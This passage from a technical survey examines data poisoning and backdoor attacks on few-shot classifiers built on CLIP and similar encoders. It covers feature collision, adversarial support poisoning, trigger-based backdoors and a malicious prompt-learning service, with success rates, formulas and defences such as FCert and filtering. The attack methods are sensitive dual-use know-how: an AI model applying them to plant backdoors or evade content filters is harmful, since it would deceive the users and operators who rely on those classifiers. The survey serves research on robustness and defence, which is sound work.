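| Rule | True class | Rival, clean | 1 poisoned | 2 poisoned | 3 poisoned | Label flips after |
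|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip-Adapter cache | 1.66 | 0.96 | 1.71 | 2.47 | 3.22 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.758 | 0.816 | 0.874 | 2 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Mean plus text | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.978 | 1.036 | 1.094 | 3 |

Tip-Adapter's exponential weighting makes the cache the easiest to attack. At a sharpness of $\beta = 5.5$, a clean example from the rival class contributes $e^{-1.65} \approx 0.19$ to the score and a true-class example contributes $e^{-1.1} \approx 0.33$. The poisoned example contributes $e^{-0.055} \approx 0.95$, almost as much as three true-class examples. Lowering $\beta$ would help, because with these similarities one poisoned example is enough to change the label only if $\beta$ is about 5 or higher. At 3.0, the value that *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* uses for the trained version of Tip-Adapter, an untrained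 cache would withstand one poisoned example but not two.

The median doesn't depend on how extreme a value is, so the attacker has to replace three of the five examples to change the label. Class names make the label harder to change because the attacker can't alter them, although this effect depends on how much weight the classifier gives them.

For the mean, the count follows from a short formula. Write $s$ for the average similarity of the true class, $r$ for that of the rival and $p$ for that of a poisoned example. With $T$ poisoned examples the rival's mean rises to $r + \frac{T}{K}(p-r)$, so the label flips once

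$$T > K\,\frac{s-r}{p-r}.$$

Here the right-hand side is $5 \times 0.10/0.29 \approx 1.7$, so the attacker needs two examples. The ratio $0.10/0.29$ doesn't depend on $K$, so the attacker always needs a little over a third of the rival class, which is 4 examples out of 10 or 6 out of 16. The same formula holds for the cache if $s$, $r$ and $p$ stand for the exponential weights. The attacker then needs about 19% of the class, which is 2 examples out of 10 or 3 out of 16. Collecting more examples therefore protects the user only if the attacker can't poison proportionally more of them.

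The ranking changes if the attacker instead alters true-class examples to make them less similar to the test image. Suppose each altered example's similarity drops to 0.10. One such example lowers the true class's mean from 0.80 to 0.66, below the rival's 0.70, so the mean now fails after one example. The mean plus text fails after two. The cache fails only after three, because an example's contribution can't fall below zero and an unaltered one contributes only 0.33. The median again fails after three. This attack is more dangerous to a plain average than feature collision because it can change a similarity by more. In this example, it lowers a similarity by 0.70, from 0.80 to 0.10, while feature collision can raise one by at most 0.30, from 0.70 to 1.

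The attacker might not be able to reach a similarity of 0.10 in practice, since there may be no picture that the encoder maps to the required embedding. Replacing a true-class picture with one from the rival class would lower the mean only to 0.78. The figures also leave out the lengths of the prototypes, which matter if the user picks the class with the nearest prototype rather than the one with the largest dot product.

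### Some images are easier to attack than others

The number of examples an attacker must poison depends as much on the gap between the two classes as on the classifier. If the rival examples had a similarity of 0.50 to the test image instead of 0.70, the attacker would have to poison four of the five to fool a classifier that uses the mean, whereas at 0.76 one would be enough.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much the choice of image matters in full-scale training. They took 100 photographs of airplanes from CIFAR-10 and tried to make the network label each one as each of the nine other classes. They used gradient matching, which alters training pictures so that learning from them has much the same effect on the network as learning the wrong label for the chosen image. With 1% of the training data poisoned,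 the average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely. The attack worked in all eight trials for 58.67% of the 900 combinations of image and class, and less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict how attack success would differ between images without running any attacks. They trained clean networks 100 times and counted how often each one labelled an image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on images that the networks often got wrong, but the rate was as low as 47.28% for some of the wrong classes on images that they consistently got right. Shafahi and colleagues found a similar effect in the network they retrained. Attacks succeeded on 70% of the airplanes it classified with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

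Both results come from networks whose layers all changed during training, so the percentages don't carry over to a frozen CLIP. The explanation probably still applies, because a smaller shift is enough to change the label of an image near the boundary, whatever the classifier. An attacker who wants to get a banned product past a filter can usually take many photographs of it, compute their embeddings and submit the one closest to a permitted class. An average over random test images therefore understates what such an attacker can do.

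### Tests on CLIP and DINOv2

Wang and colleagues ran both attacks against few-shot classifiers built on CLIP and on DINOv2, a Meta model that encodes only images. The photographs came from CUB200-2011 (200 species of birds), CIFAR-FS and *tiered*ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet). The tasks were 5-way 5-shot, 10-way 10-shot and 15-way 15-shot. For each task, they drew 20 random support sets with one test image per class, giving 100 test images in the smallest setting and 300 in the largest.

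The attacker prepared a new poisoned support set for every test image. In the group attack, the attacker picked the wrong class whose prototype was closest to the test image and applied feature collision to $T$ random examples from that class. In the individual attack, the attacker applied feature collision to $T$ random examples in every wrong class and the push-away attack to $T$ examples of the true class.

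Without poisoning, ProtoNet and linear probing were about as accurate as FCert, Wang and colleagues' classifier, which discards the most extreme distances before averaging. Under attack, ProtoNet and linear probing withstood only a small number of poisoned examples. Their accuracy against this one attack fell below FCert's certified accuracy, which is the minimum guaranteed against any attack of the same size. This held for both encoders and both kinds of attack.

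The individual attack can also break FCert if $T$ is large. In a 15-way 15-shot test on the bird photographs, FCert discarded the five largest and five smallest distances in each class. Its accuracy was 98.0% without poisoning and 94.0% with four poisoned examples per class. It fell to 53.6% with six and to zero with eight, which is more than half of each class.

In these tests, Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0, so the attacker didn't have to hide the changes and the poisoned images could look like anything. The best possible poison is then a copy of the test image with the wrong label, because its embedding distance is exactly zero. Shafahi and colleagues had already described planting the mislabelled test image as the obvious attack for someone who controls the labels, and they devised the clean-label version for attackers who don't. Wang and colleagues' dog-to-cat illustration is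 a clean-label attack, but their accuracy figures don't measure how often such attacks work. The success rate could be lower when visible changes are limited.

In other ways the tests probably understate the danger. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything, but the attack uses only the encoder's weights, the test image and its true label. The group attack also uses the support examples to find the closest wrong class. The attacker then poisons random examples of that class, although replacing those least similar to the test image would raise the mean more. The group attack also leaves the true class unchanged, even though the plain average in the example above was most sensitive to changes in that class. In their own analysis of FCert, Wang and colleagues conclude that the best group attack may divide its budget between the true class and one rival. ProtoNet may therefore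 be weaker against group attacks than the measured accuracy suggests.

In the 5-way 5-shot setting, Wang and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with two fully connected layers, and separately retrained the whole encoder together with a linear layer. All three versions had similar accuracy under the individual attack. Retraining the encoder therefore gave little protection, unlike in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment with a single poisoned picture. This may be because the attack does not limit how much a poisoned image's appearance can change. Early layers can learn to separate a dog from a slightly altered cat, but they cannot learn to separate the test image from a near-copy of itself.

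In some scenarios the retrained encoder did especially badly, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on so few examples. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) traces such failures in few-shot CLIP training to the Adam optimiser and reports that plain stochastic gradient descent succeeds. Some of the low accuracy may therefore have come from how the encoder was trained rather than from the poisoned examples.

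Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't rule out such attacks. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on newsgroup posts, using embedding services from Google and OpenAI that don't give users gradients. To push the true class away, they replaced its posts with posts on another topic. FCert again did better than the undefended classifiers.

### Newer attacks and adapters that use class names

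Feature collision is still a standard test for defences. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) use it in *SAGE* alongside gradient matching and bullseye polytope, which surrounds the test image's embedding with several poisoned examples instead of placing each one on top of it. This suits linear classifiers, because one that labels all the surrounding points "cat" must give the same label to everything between them, including the test image. The attack can then succeed even if no single poisoned example's embedding matches the test image's.

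None of this work covers the adapters that combine support examples with class names. Lai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had explored how robust these adapters are to poisoning. There seems to be no attack published since then that poisons the support set of Tip-Adapter, LP++ or CoOp to change the label of one chosen image. The closest recent work is probably the attack by Yao and colleagues, which also targets a single image but poisons CLIP's pre-training data.

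Judging from how the adapters work, Tip-Adapter-F may be more vulnerable than the untrained version because it also trains on the poisoned example. That example has nearly the same embedding as the test image, so reducing its loss should also raise the rival class's score and lower the true class's score on the test image.

The effect on CoOp is harder to predict. Its 16 trainable vectors contain several thousand numbers, probably enough to fit one odd example. But since all classes share these vectors in the standard version, fitting that example may make other support examples harder to classify. An experiment could settle this with little effort, because the code for feature collision, CLIP and CoOp is public.

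## What can a poisoned support set do to images the attacker has not seen?

Feature collision requires the test image in advance, and many attackers won't have it. A competitor who wants a shop's product classifier to fail can try to lower its accuracy on all test images. A seller of banned goods may want a method that works on every photograph they will upload, and would rather plant a backdoor, which leaves the classifier accurate except on images that carry a trigger pattern the attacker chose. Researchers have tried both attacks, though mostly on networks much smaller than CLIP.

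### Lowering accuracy on every test image

The early experiments used meta-learning, in which a developer trains a network on many small classification tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few labelled examples. *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meta-Attack, an attack on such networks in which the attacker knows the network and how it adapts to a new task.

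The attacker wants altered support examples that produce a bad classifier. Let $h_{\tilde S}$ be the classifier that results from the altered support set $\tilde S$, and let $R$ be a set of correctly labelled reference images. The attacker looks for the $\tilde S$ that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell\big(h_{\tilde S}(x),\,y\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The attacker may alter at most $T$ examples and change each pixel by at most a fixed amount.

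Ideally $R$ would consist of the future test images, but the attacker gets no feedback from them, so Meta-Attack uses the unaltered support examples instead. According to *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021), the attacker can only hope that the damage will carry over to the test images.

The attacker searches by projected gradient descent, as in the push-away attack, but has to build a new classifier from the current support set at each step. To compute how the loss on $R$ depends on each pixel, the attacker differentiates through the whole process that turns the support set into a classifier. Xu and colleagues choose which pictures to alter one at a time, always taking the one that raises the loss most.

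The tests mainly used MAML, a method that learns starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent on the support set give a good classifier. The network had only four convolutional layers. Each task was 5-way 5-shot, meaning five classes with five support examples each, so there were 25 support examples and random guessing would get 20% right. The two datasets were Mini-ImageNet, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The table gives the accuracy on unseen test images.

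| Altered examples (of 25) | Mini-ImageNet, 1 training step | Mini-ImageNet, 10 training steps | Omniglot, 10 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.2% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% | 80.9% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% | 62.4% |
| 10, random noise | 62.2% | 65.4% | 99.0% |

Altering one photograph lowered accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by 10 to 15 percentage points, even though no pixel could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the direction of the changes rather than their size. With ten altered photographs, MAML did worse than a network that started from random weights, which means the attack had cancelled everything MAML gained from meta-learning. The handwritten characters were much harder to attack, although Xu and colleagues let each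 pixel change by up to 30% of its range.

The Mini-ImageNet figures cover only tasks on which the clean classifier got more than 55% right. Xu and colleagues left out the others because attacking a classifier that already fails would show little.

In another experiment, the attacker tried to make the network fail on a single class. When the attacker altered all five examples of that class, MAML's accuracy on the class's test images fell to around 10%. MAML also got worse at recognising a class when the attacker altered only examples of a different class, most noticeably after a single training step. This indirect attack had hardly any effect on ProtoNet. That fits how ProtoNet works, since altering a dog picture moves the dog prototype but not the cat prototype.

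### Adversarial support poisoning

*Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2021) introduced an attack of the same form with a different reference set. The attacker uses extra labelled images of the same classes, separate from the support set, as $R$. This should better predict how the classifier will treat unseen images, but the attacker has to collect more data. Finding 20 or 50 extra photographs is easy unless the classes are rare.

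The largest tests are in a follow-up paper by the same three researchers, *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022). They mainly attacked Simple CNAPs, in which a separate network adapts an 18-layer image encoder to each task, using the whole support set to scale and shift the features inside the encoder. The classifier then compares test images with prototypes, as ProtoNet does. Poisoned examples can therefore do harm both by moving the prototypes and by changing the encoder that produces every embedding. Oldewage and colleagues report similar results for attacks on MAML, ProtoNet and an earlier version of CNAPs.

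The attacker altered 20% of the examples in every class, which is an individual attack with $T = K/5$. Each pixel could change by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 on a scale of 255. The test tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that combines several image collections, and had support sets of up to 500 images. The last column of the table is for the swap attack, a simpler attack explained below.

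| Image collection | Clean | Attacked, reference images | Attacked, unseen images | Swap attack, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| Quick, Draw! sketches | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
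| MNIST digits | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |
| Average of all ten collections | 65.3% | 11.7% | 21.3% | 51.2% |

The attack removed nearly all of the classifier's ability to classify photographs, and the 2021 paper reports that predictions can become worse than chance. Accuracy was lower on the reference images than on unseen ones because the attacker had fitted the changes to the reference images, but the difference averaged only about ten points. The attacker doesn't seem to need to know the test images, as long as they have a few dozen similar ones.

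Drawings and digits were again harder to attack than photographs. Ease of classification alone doesn't explain this, because the flower photographs were about as easy to classify as the digits before the attack, yet accuracy on them fell to 27.7%.

Oldewage and colleagues believed they were the first to poison a trained few-shot classifier, although Xu and colleagues had published such an attack the year before. Oldewage and colleagues don't compare the two attacks, and the published figures come from experiments with different networks, pixel limits and shares of poisoned examples, so it is unclear how much the extra reference images add.

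### Ordinary adversarial images as poison

The swap attack starts with ordinary adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so that a finished classifier mislabels them. The attacker builds a classifier from clean support examples, alters some additional pictures until the classifier mislabels them, and then adds those pictures to the support set under their correct labels. This takes far less computation than working backwards through the classifier's adaptation to the task, because the attacker treats the classifier as fixed. The attacker also alters each picture only to make the classifier mislabel that picture.

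Adversarial support poisoning cut average accuracy by 44 points on the network for which the attacker prepared the images, compared with 14 for the swap attack. But an attacker may not know which network the user has. Oldewage and colleagues prepared poisoned examples on one version of Simple CNAPs and tried them on another, whose encoder had the same 18-layer design and nearly the same training but no task-specific adjustments. These tests used CIFAR-100 and changed pixel values by up to 30% of their range.

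| Share of support set poisoned | Known network: clean | Joint attack | Swap attack | Other network: clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.2% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 39.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 32.4% | 44.6% | 55.1% | 51.7% | 48.4% |

On the other network, the joint attack had no advantage. At 20% it was slightly less effective than the swap attack and lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 3.4 points, whereas it had halved the accuracy of the network it was made for. For the 20% row, Oldewage and colleagues also varied the clean pictures during the search to try to make the attack less dependent on any particular support set. The results would probably be weaker still if the changes had to be invisible. Oldewage and colleagues call a limit of 30% mostly imperceptible, but it is nearly ten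 times the limit Xu and colleagues used on photographs.

One possible explanation is that the two encoders represent the same pictures differently, so a change that moves a picture towards the wrong class in one encoder may not do so in the other. Another is that the attack overfits, exploiting quirks of one network and one particular support set. Switching off parts of the encoder at random during the search, a standard remedy for overfitting, made little difference. Starting the search from ordinary adversarial images didn't help either.

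The attacks transferred better when the attacker could see how the other network labelled the support pictures and used those labels to prepare the attack. With half the set poisoned, the joint attack then cut that network's accuracy from 43.9% to 19.2%. The swap attack benefited just as much, cutting accuracy to 21.4%, so the joint attack again had no clear advantage. Oldewage and colleagues conclude that their attack transfers too poorly to be a practical threat.

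This conclusion is less comforting for users of CLIP, because its weights are public. The attacker still has to guess which version the user will choose, and a wrong guess becomes more likely as CLIP's successors multiply. No one seems to have published a test of how well such poison transfers between CLIP-type encoders.

### What would this do to a classifier on CLIP?

There also seems to be no published test of Meta-Attack or adversarial support poisoning on CLIP, although the mathematics suggests what to expect from ProtoNet. If the attacker moves the embeddings of $T$ of a class's $K$ examples by $d_1,\dots,d_T$, the class's score for a test image with embedding $f$ changes by

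$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{T} f^\top d_i .$$

Test images of one class have similar embeddings, so a change to the support set that lowers the class's score for one of them will usually lower it for the rest. The attacker can find such a change using a few other pictures of the class. In the numerical example for a single test image, pushing a support example away lowered its similarity from 0.80 to 0.10. If the attacker can do the same to a fifth of the class's support examples, and these end up just as far from every image of the class, the class's mean similarity drops by 0.14. The classifier then mislabels every test image of the class that it previously got right by a margin of less than 0.14. The loss in accuracy depends on how many images have such a small margin.

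The changes add up in this formula, with one term for each altered example, so the best way to alter one picture hardly depends on how the attacker alters the others. The advantage that Oldewage and colleagues gained by preparing the pictures jointly may come largely from the network that adjusts the encoder to the task, which CLIP lacks. On ProtoNet with a frozen encoder, pictures prepared one at a time might do nearly as much damage as a set prepared jointly.

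The frozen encoder also removes one of the two ways in which poison harms Simple CNAPs, so accuracy may fall less, but it makes a poisoned support set easy to find. *Advances in Meta-Learning, Robustness, and Second-Order Optimisation in Deep Learning*, a Cambridge thesis that covers adversarial support poisoning, notes that such sets are especially easy to compute when the learner adapts by a differentiable calculation. The thesis discusses this for networks like Simple CNAPs, but taking an average is a very simple differentiable calculation too. Finding a poisoned set for a linear probe is harder, because an exact search would have to work backwards through perhaps hundreds of training steps, compared with at most ten in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

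A general loss of accuracy is also easy to notice, since a user who tests the classifier on a few trustworthy images is unlikely to accept 15% accuracy where 50% is normal. An attacker who wants to stay hidden could settle for a smaller loss, because an unlucky choice of unaltered images can also produce a poor few-shot classifier. In their 2021 paper, Oldewage and colleagues also propose a defence based on adversarial training, which made their networks considerably more robust to poisoning and to altered test images. This defence changes how the few-shot learner is trained, so someone who keeps CLIP's encoders as they are can't simply add it.

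### Why do ordinary backdoors fail on a few examples?

A backdoor avoids an obvious loss of accuracy. In the classic version, BadNets, the attacker pastes a small pattern onto some training pictures and labels them all as the target class. A network trained on them learns to associate the pattern with that class, so the attacker can later paste the pattern onto any picture to make the network assign it to the target class.

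Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, found that none of six known backdoor attacks combined a high success rate with good accuracy on clean pictures when the support set had 25 examples. They tested the attacks on 5-way 5-shot tasks with photographs from Mini-ImageNet. Their main classifier was Baseline++, which trains a single layer on top of a pre-trained encoder and so resembles a linear probe.

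Adding a small patch to the corner of a photograph barely changes its embedding. A classifier can learn to use that slight difference from thousands of examples, but not reliably from five per class. Poisoning more of the pictures helps the classifier learn the patch but makes it worse at recognizing the real classes, while poisoning very few leaves the patch with no effect. WaNet, for example, which bends the picture slightly instead of adding a patch, reached a success rate of 59.7% but reduced clean accuracy from 71.4% to 46.2%.

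*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) notes that a backdoor can work with 0.01% of CLIP's pre-training data poisoned. In a set of 400 million pairs, this would be 40,000 copies of the trigger. One poisoned image in a support set of 50 is 2%, a share 200 times as large, but it provides only one copy of the trigger. An ordinary backdoor apparently needs many repetitions, and a support set is too small to hold them.

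The attacker also has trouble hiding the poisoning. BadNets requires wrong labels, and mislabelling one picture per class affects a fifth of a 5-shot support set. Attacks that keep the labels correct often leave the pattern visible, and a user who looks through 25 pictures may well notice the same odd patch several times.

### Attracting and repelling

Liu and colleagues get around this by leaving the trigger out of the support set. Their attacker first designs a patch that changes the embedding of any picture as much as possible. The patch covers 16 by 16 pixels of an 84 by 84 picture, or 3.6% of the area. Pictures with the patch are far from normal pictures in the embedding space, so even a classifier with few examples can draw a boundary between them.

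The attacker then moves the support examples in relation to that region. Write $x^{\text{trig}}$ for a support picture $x$ with the patch pasted on, $E$ for the encoder and $d$ for the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. For every picture in the target class the attacker looks for an altered version $x'$ that makes

$$d\big(E(x'),E(x^{\text{trig}})\big)+\lambda_1\, d\big(E(x'),E(x)\big)$$

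as small as possible. This is the attractive perturbation. It gives the picture an embedding close to the one it would have with the patch, while the second term keeps it from straying too far from its original embedding. For every picture in the other classes the attacker makes

$$d\big(E(x'),E(x^{\text{trig}})\big)-\lambda_2\, d\big(E(x'),E(x)\big)$$

as large as possible. This repulsive perturbation moves the picture away from the trigger's region, again with a penalty for straying. No pixel changes by more than 8 on a scale of 255, and all labels stay correct.

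The method resembles feature collision, except that the altered examples approach the region of feature space where images with the trigger patch fall, rather than one particular test image. A classifier trained on these examples treats that region as part of the target class. The attacker can then move any image into that region by adding the patch.

The table compares this attack with three older ones. The success rate is how often the classifier assigns test images that contain the trigger to the target class.

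| Attack | Baseline++: success | Baseline++: clean accuracy | MAML: success | MAML: clean accuracy | ProtoNet: success | ProtoNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 19.2% | 71.4% | 18.1% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 69.9% |
| BadNets | 36.2% | 64.4% | 50.4% | 53.6% | 20.6% | 49.9% |
| Refool | 69.8% | 65.3% | 50.4% | 54.1% | 17.1% | 51.1% |
| TUAP | 34.8% | 64.9% | 77.1% | 58.6% | n/a | n/a |
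| Attracting and repelling | 89.1% | 65.5% | 81.2% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 61.6% |

Refool disguises the trigger as a faint reflection, and TUAP keeps the labels correct but leaves a visible pattern. Against MAML, TUAP was nearly as effective as the new attack, but it doesn't apply to ProtoNet because it needs a trained classifier to attack.

The success rates are slightly inflated. Without any poisoning the rate is already 17% to 19%, about what we would expect if a fifth of the test pictures belong to the target class. If so, the 60.1% on ProtoNet means that the trigger changed the label of about half of the pictures from other classes. The corrected figure for Baseline++ is about 86%, so the attack is still very effective on that model. ProtoNet may be more resistant because it only averages the support examples and doesn't train on them, which limits how sharply it can separate the trigger's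 region from the rest.

The attack's changes to the pixels are invisible, but it measurably lowered clean accuracy, by about 6 points for Baseline++ and 8 for ProtoNet. A user without a clean classifier to compare with would hardly notice the drop.

The most important limitation is that the attacker altered all 25 support examples. When Liu and colleagues altered only the five in the target class, the success rate on Baseline++ fell from 89.1% to 54.0%, and when they altered only the other 20, it fell to 73.8%. The rates rose with the number of altered pictures while clean accuracy hardly changed, so an attacker should alter as many as possible. Someone who publishes a complete support set for others to download can alter all of it, but an attacker who slips one or two pictures into a search result can't expect anything like these rates.

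The number of examples per class makes less difference if the attacker controls all of them. The attack's success rate was 77.1% even with one example per class, and it levelled off above about 15 examples. The size of the patch mattered more. The success rate was 36.6% with a patch of 6 by 6 pixels and 99.1% with one of 26 by 26. The larger patch covers almost a tenth of the picture and would be obvious to anyone looking at the test image.

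The backdoor also survived several standard countermeasures. Changing the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue of images lowered the attack's success rate by at most about one percentage point. The rate was still above 80% after ten more rounds of training on the clean support set. Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small pattern that makes a classifier assign any image to one class, gave the classifier a score of 0.67, well below its detection threshold of 2. These tests used only the small encoder and countermeasures that Liu and colleagues chose, so they don't show that every countermeasure would fail.

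Liu and colleagues also mention a legitimate use for such a backdoor. The owner of an image dataset could plant one in the data and later test whether someone else's classifier reacts to the trigger. A reaction would suggest that the classifier was trained on the dataset without permission.

### Results on CLIP's image encoders

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack with four of CLIP's image encoders in place of the small network. Two are convolutional networks and two are vision transformers.

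| CLIP image encoder | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 86.6% | 94.4% |
| ResNet101 | 91.1% | 81.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.9% | 99.8% |

This is the most direct evidence that a poisoned support set can plant a backdoor in a classifier built on CLIP. The attack worked better on three of the four encoders than on the small network. Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embeddings separate the classes so well that the trigger has room to move an image away from all of them. If they are right, newer and better encoders could be at least as vulnerable. ResNet101 is a reason for caution about this trend, because it gave a more accurate classifier than ResNet50 but a less reliable backdoor.

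The table doesn't give clean accuracy without poisoning, so we can't tell how much the attack lowers it for CLIP. The experiment also used only the image encoders, without the class names, and the attacker again controlled the whole support set.

The attacker needed to know which encoder the user had. When Liu and colleagues prepared poisoned support sets on one of three small networks and used them on another, the success rate dropped to about 20%. A classifier without a backdoor scores nearly the same, so the attack did not transfer, although they describe the transfer as poor. Preparing the pictures against several networks at once raised the rate to just over 40%. Oldewage and colleagues found much the same with their attack, so an attacker who can't find out which encoder the user has will probably struggle with either method. Neither experiment tested transfer between versions of CLIP.

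### A malicious prompt-learning service

A much stronger attacker can choose how the classifier learns. In *BadCLIP* (2024), Bai, Gao and colleagues consider a customer who pays a third party to adapt CLIP by prompt learning. The third party is malicious and hands back prompts that contain a backdoor, while CLIP's own weights stay the same. (Another attack from about the same time is also called BadCLIP, but it poisons CLIP's training data.)

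CoOp learns one set of word vectors and uses it for every picture. Bai and colleagues build on its successor, CoCoOp, in which a small network generates vectors from each picture's embedding. Their trigger is faint noise over the whole picture that changes no pixel by more than 4 on a scale of 255. The noise changes the picture's embedding and, through the generated vectors, the text embeddings of the classes, so that the embeddings of the picture and the target class's name move closer together.

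The attacker trains the generator and the trigger jointly on 16 pictures per class. The loss combines the cross-entropy on clean pictures with their correct labels and the cross-entropy on pictures with the trigger, labelled as the target class. The attacker first adjusts the trigger alone for a few rounds, because training both from scratch gave worse results.

The results below are averages over the 11 standard datasets for few-shot CLIP. Bai and colleagues trained on half of the classes in each dataset and tested on both halves.

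| Method | Clean accuracy, trained classes | Clean accuracy, new classes | Success, trained classes | Success, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.3% | 74.2% | | |
| CoOp, no attack | 82.7% | 63.2% | | |
| CoCoOp, no attack | 80.5% | 71.7% | | |
| Backdoor with fixed prompts | 76.2% | 62.7% | 95.3% | 2.2% |
| BadCLIP | 79.6% | 69.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The poisoned classifier is almost as accurate as an unpoisoned CoCoOp, so its accuracy is unlikely to alert the customer. The attacker doesn't need images from the customer's task. A generator and trigger that Bai and colleagues trained on ImageNet succeeded 99.98% of the time on average across the ten other datasets. The attack also worked on two versions of OpenCLIP, a later open reproduction of CLIP, with success rates of 98.8% and 99.9%.

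This doesn't mean that altered support examples could do the same. The attacker in BadCLIP writes the loss function, chooses the architecture and delivers the finished prompts. A data poisoner can change some pictures, but the user still chooses the method and trains the prompts to fit the labels. Users who train prompts on their own computers are therefore safe from the BadCLIP attacker but still vulnerable to poisoned pictures.

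The version with fixed prompts is the most informative for data poisoning, because it works like CoOp at test time. Its success rate of 95.3% on trained classes shows that a few word vectors can hold a backdoor while the encoders and the text of the class names stay the same. But the attacker chose those vectors with the trigger in mind. Bai and colleagues' results don't show whether an honest user who trained on a few altered pictures would ever get similar vectors, and that question remains open.

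### Work from 2025 and 2026

In most recent research on CLIP backdoors, the attacker is still powerful. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses no trigger pattern. It labels unaltered pictures of a particular concept as the target class, so that the classifier later assigns any picture with that concept to that class. Leaving the pixels unchanged would make the attack attractive for poisoning a support set. But its attacker controls the whole training process as well as the data, and wrong labels would stand out in a set of 50 pictures.

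*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a way for customers of a prompt-learning service to check a finished prompt-tuned CLIP for backdoors. It tries to reconstruct the trigger and doesn't need the attacker's training images. One of its tests uses a modified BadCLIP, trained so that only the exact trigger activates the backdoor. This makes the trigger harder to find, because close variations don't work.

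*Neural Antidote* (2025) uses few-shot examples to remove a backdoor from a CLIP model. The backdoor comes from training data in which 0.3% of 500,000 image-caption pairs were poisoned, with "banana" as the target class. The user learns new prompts from 16 clean ImageNet pictures per class. The method relies on those pictures being clean, so an attacker who could poison both the model and the support set might interfere with the repair.

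None of these three papers tests an attacker who can alter only some of the support examples. The evidence for that attacker still comes mainly from small meta-learned networks, where altering a fifth of the examples was enough to ruin accuracy on photographs. In the published backdoor results on CLIP, the attacker either alters the entire support set or trains the prompts.

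## Can users find the poisoned examples before they use them?

A user who has downloaded 50 images could try to remove the poisoned ones before building a classifier. Looking through the images won't reveal clean-label poison, so the user needs software that examines them or their embeddings. Researchers have developed several such checks. Some work very well against the attacks their developers tested, but their developers haven't proved that an attacker can't evade them.

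### Outliers in a class of five

A common way to clean data is to average the examples of a class and remove those far from the average. This works much better with thousands of examples than with five or ten. For instance, one rule removes any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. But an extreme value also increases the standard deviation, so none of $n$ values can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations from their mean, which is 1.79 for five values and 2.85 for ten. The rule could never remove a poisoned example from a 5-shot or 10-shot class, however extreme the example was.

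A stricter threshold would also remove clean examples. Five photographs of dogs might include a puppy on a sofa and a greyhound racing, and a user wants that variety because the test images will vary too.

Several poisoned examples can also make each other harder to detect by shifting the class mean. Suppose the clean examples of a 5-shot class are at 0 on some scale and the poisoned ones are at 1. With one poisoned example, the mean is 0.2, and the poisoned example is four times as far from it as the clean ones. With two, the mean is 0.4 and the distances are 0.6 and 0.4, a difference that natural variation can easily mask. With three, the mean is 0.6, and the clean examples are farther from it than the poisoned ones.

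The user could instead compare the examples with a large outside collection of clean images. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, by Tan, Chong and colleagues, includes two general outlier detectors as baselines. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. ODIN flags an image if the classifier's highest class probability is low. Both did well in some settings and failed in others, even though the researchers tuned Isolation Forest using poisoned examples, which a user wouldn't have.

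### Filter the images and compare

Tan and colleagues propose a different test, based on their finding that the images in a poisoned support set are unusually consistent with each other. They altered all five support images of one class so that the classifier would mislabel that class's test images. They then set one of the five aside and classified it using the other four. ProtoNet on Mini-ImageNet classified the held-out image correctly 67.9% of the time when the images were clean and at least 99.3% of the time when they were poisoned. A user who checks only whether a class is consistent would trust the poisoned class more than a clean one.

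The detection method checks whether this agreement survives a filter that removes fine pixel changes:

1. Set one example $q$ of the class aside at random and keep the others as a reduced support set $S$.
2. Classify $q$ with $S$ and record the scores of all classes, $h(S,q)$.
3. Run the images in $S$, but not $q$, through the filter $r$.
4. Classify $q$ again with the filtered images and record $h(r(S),q)$.
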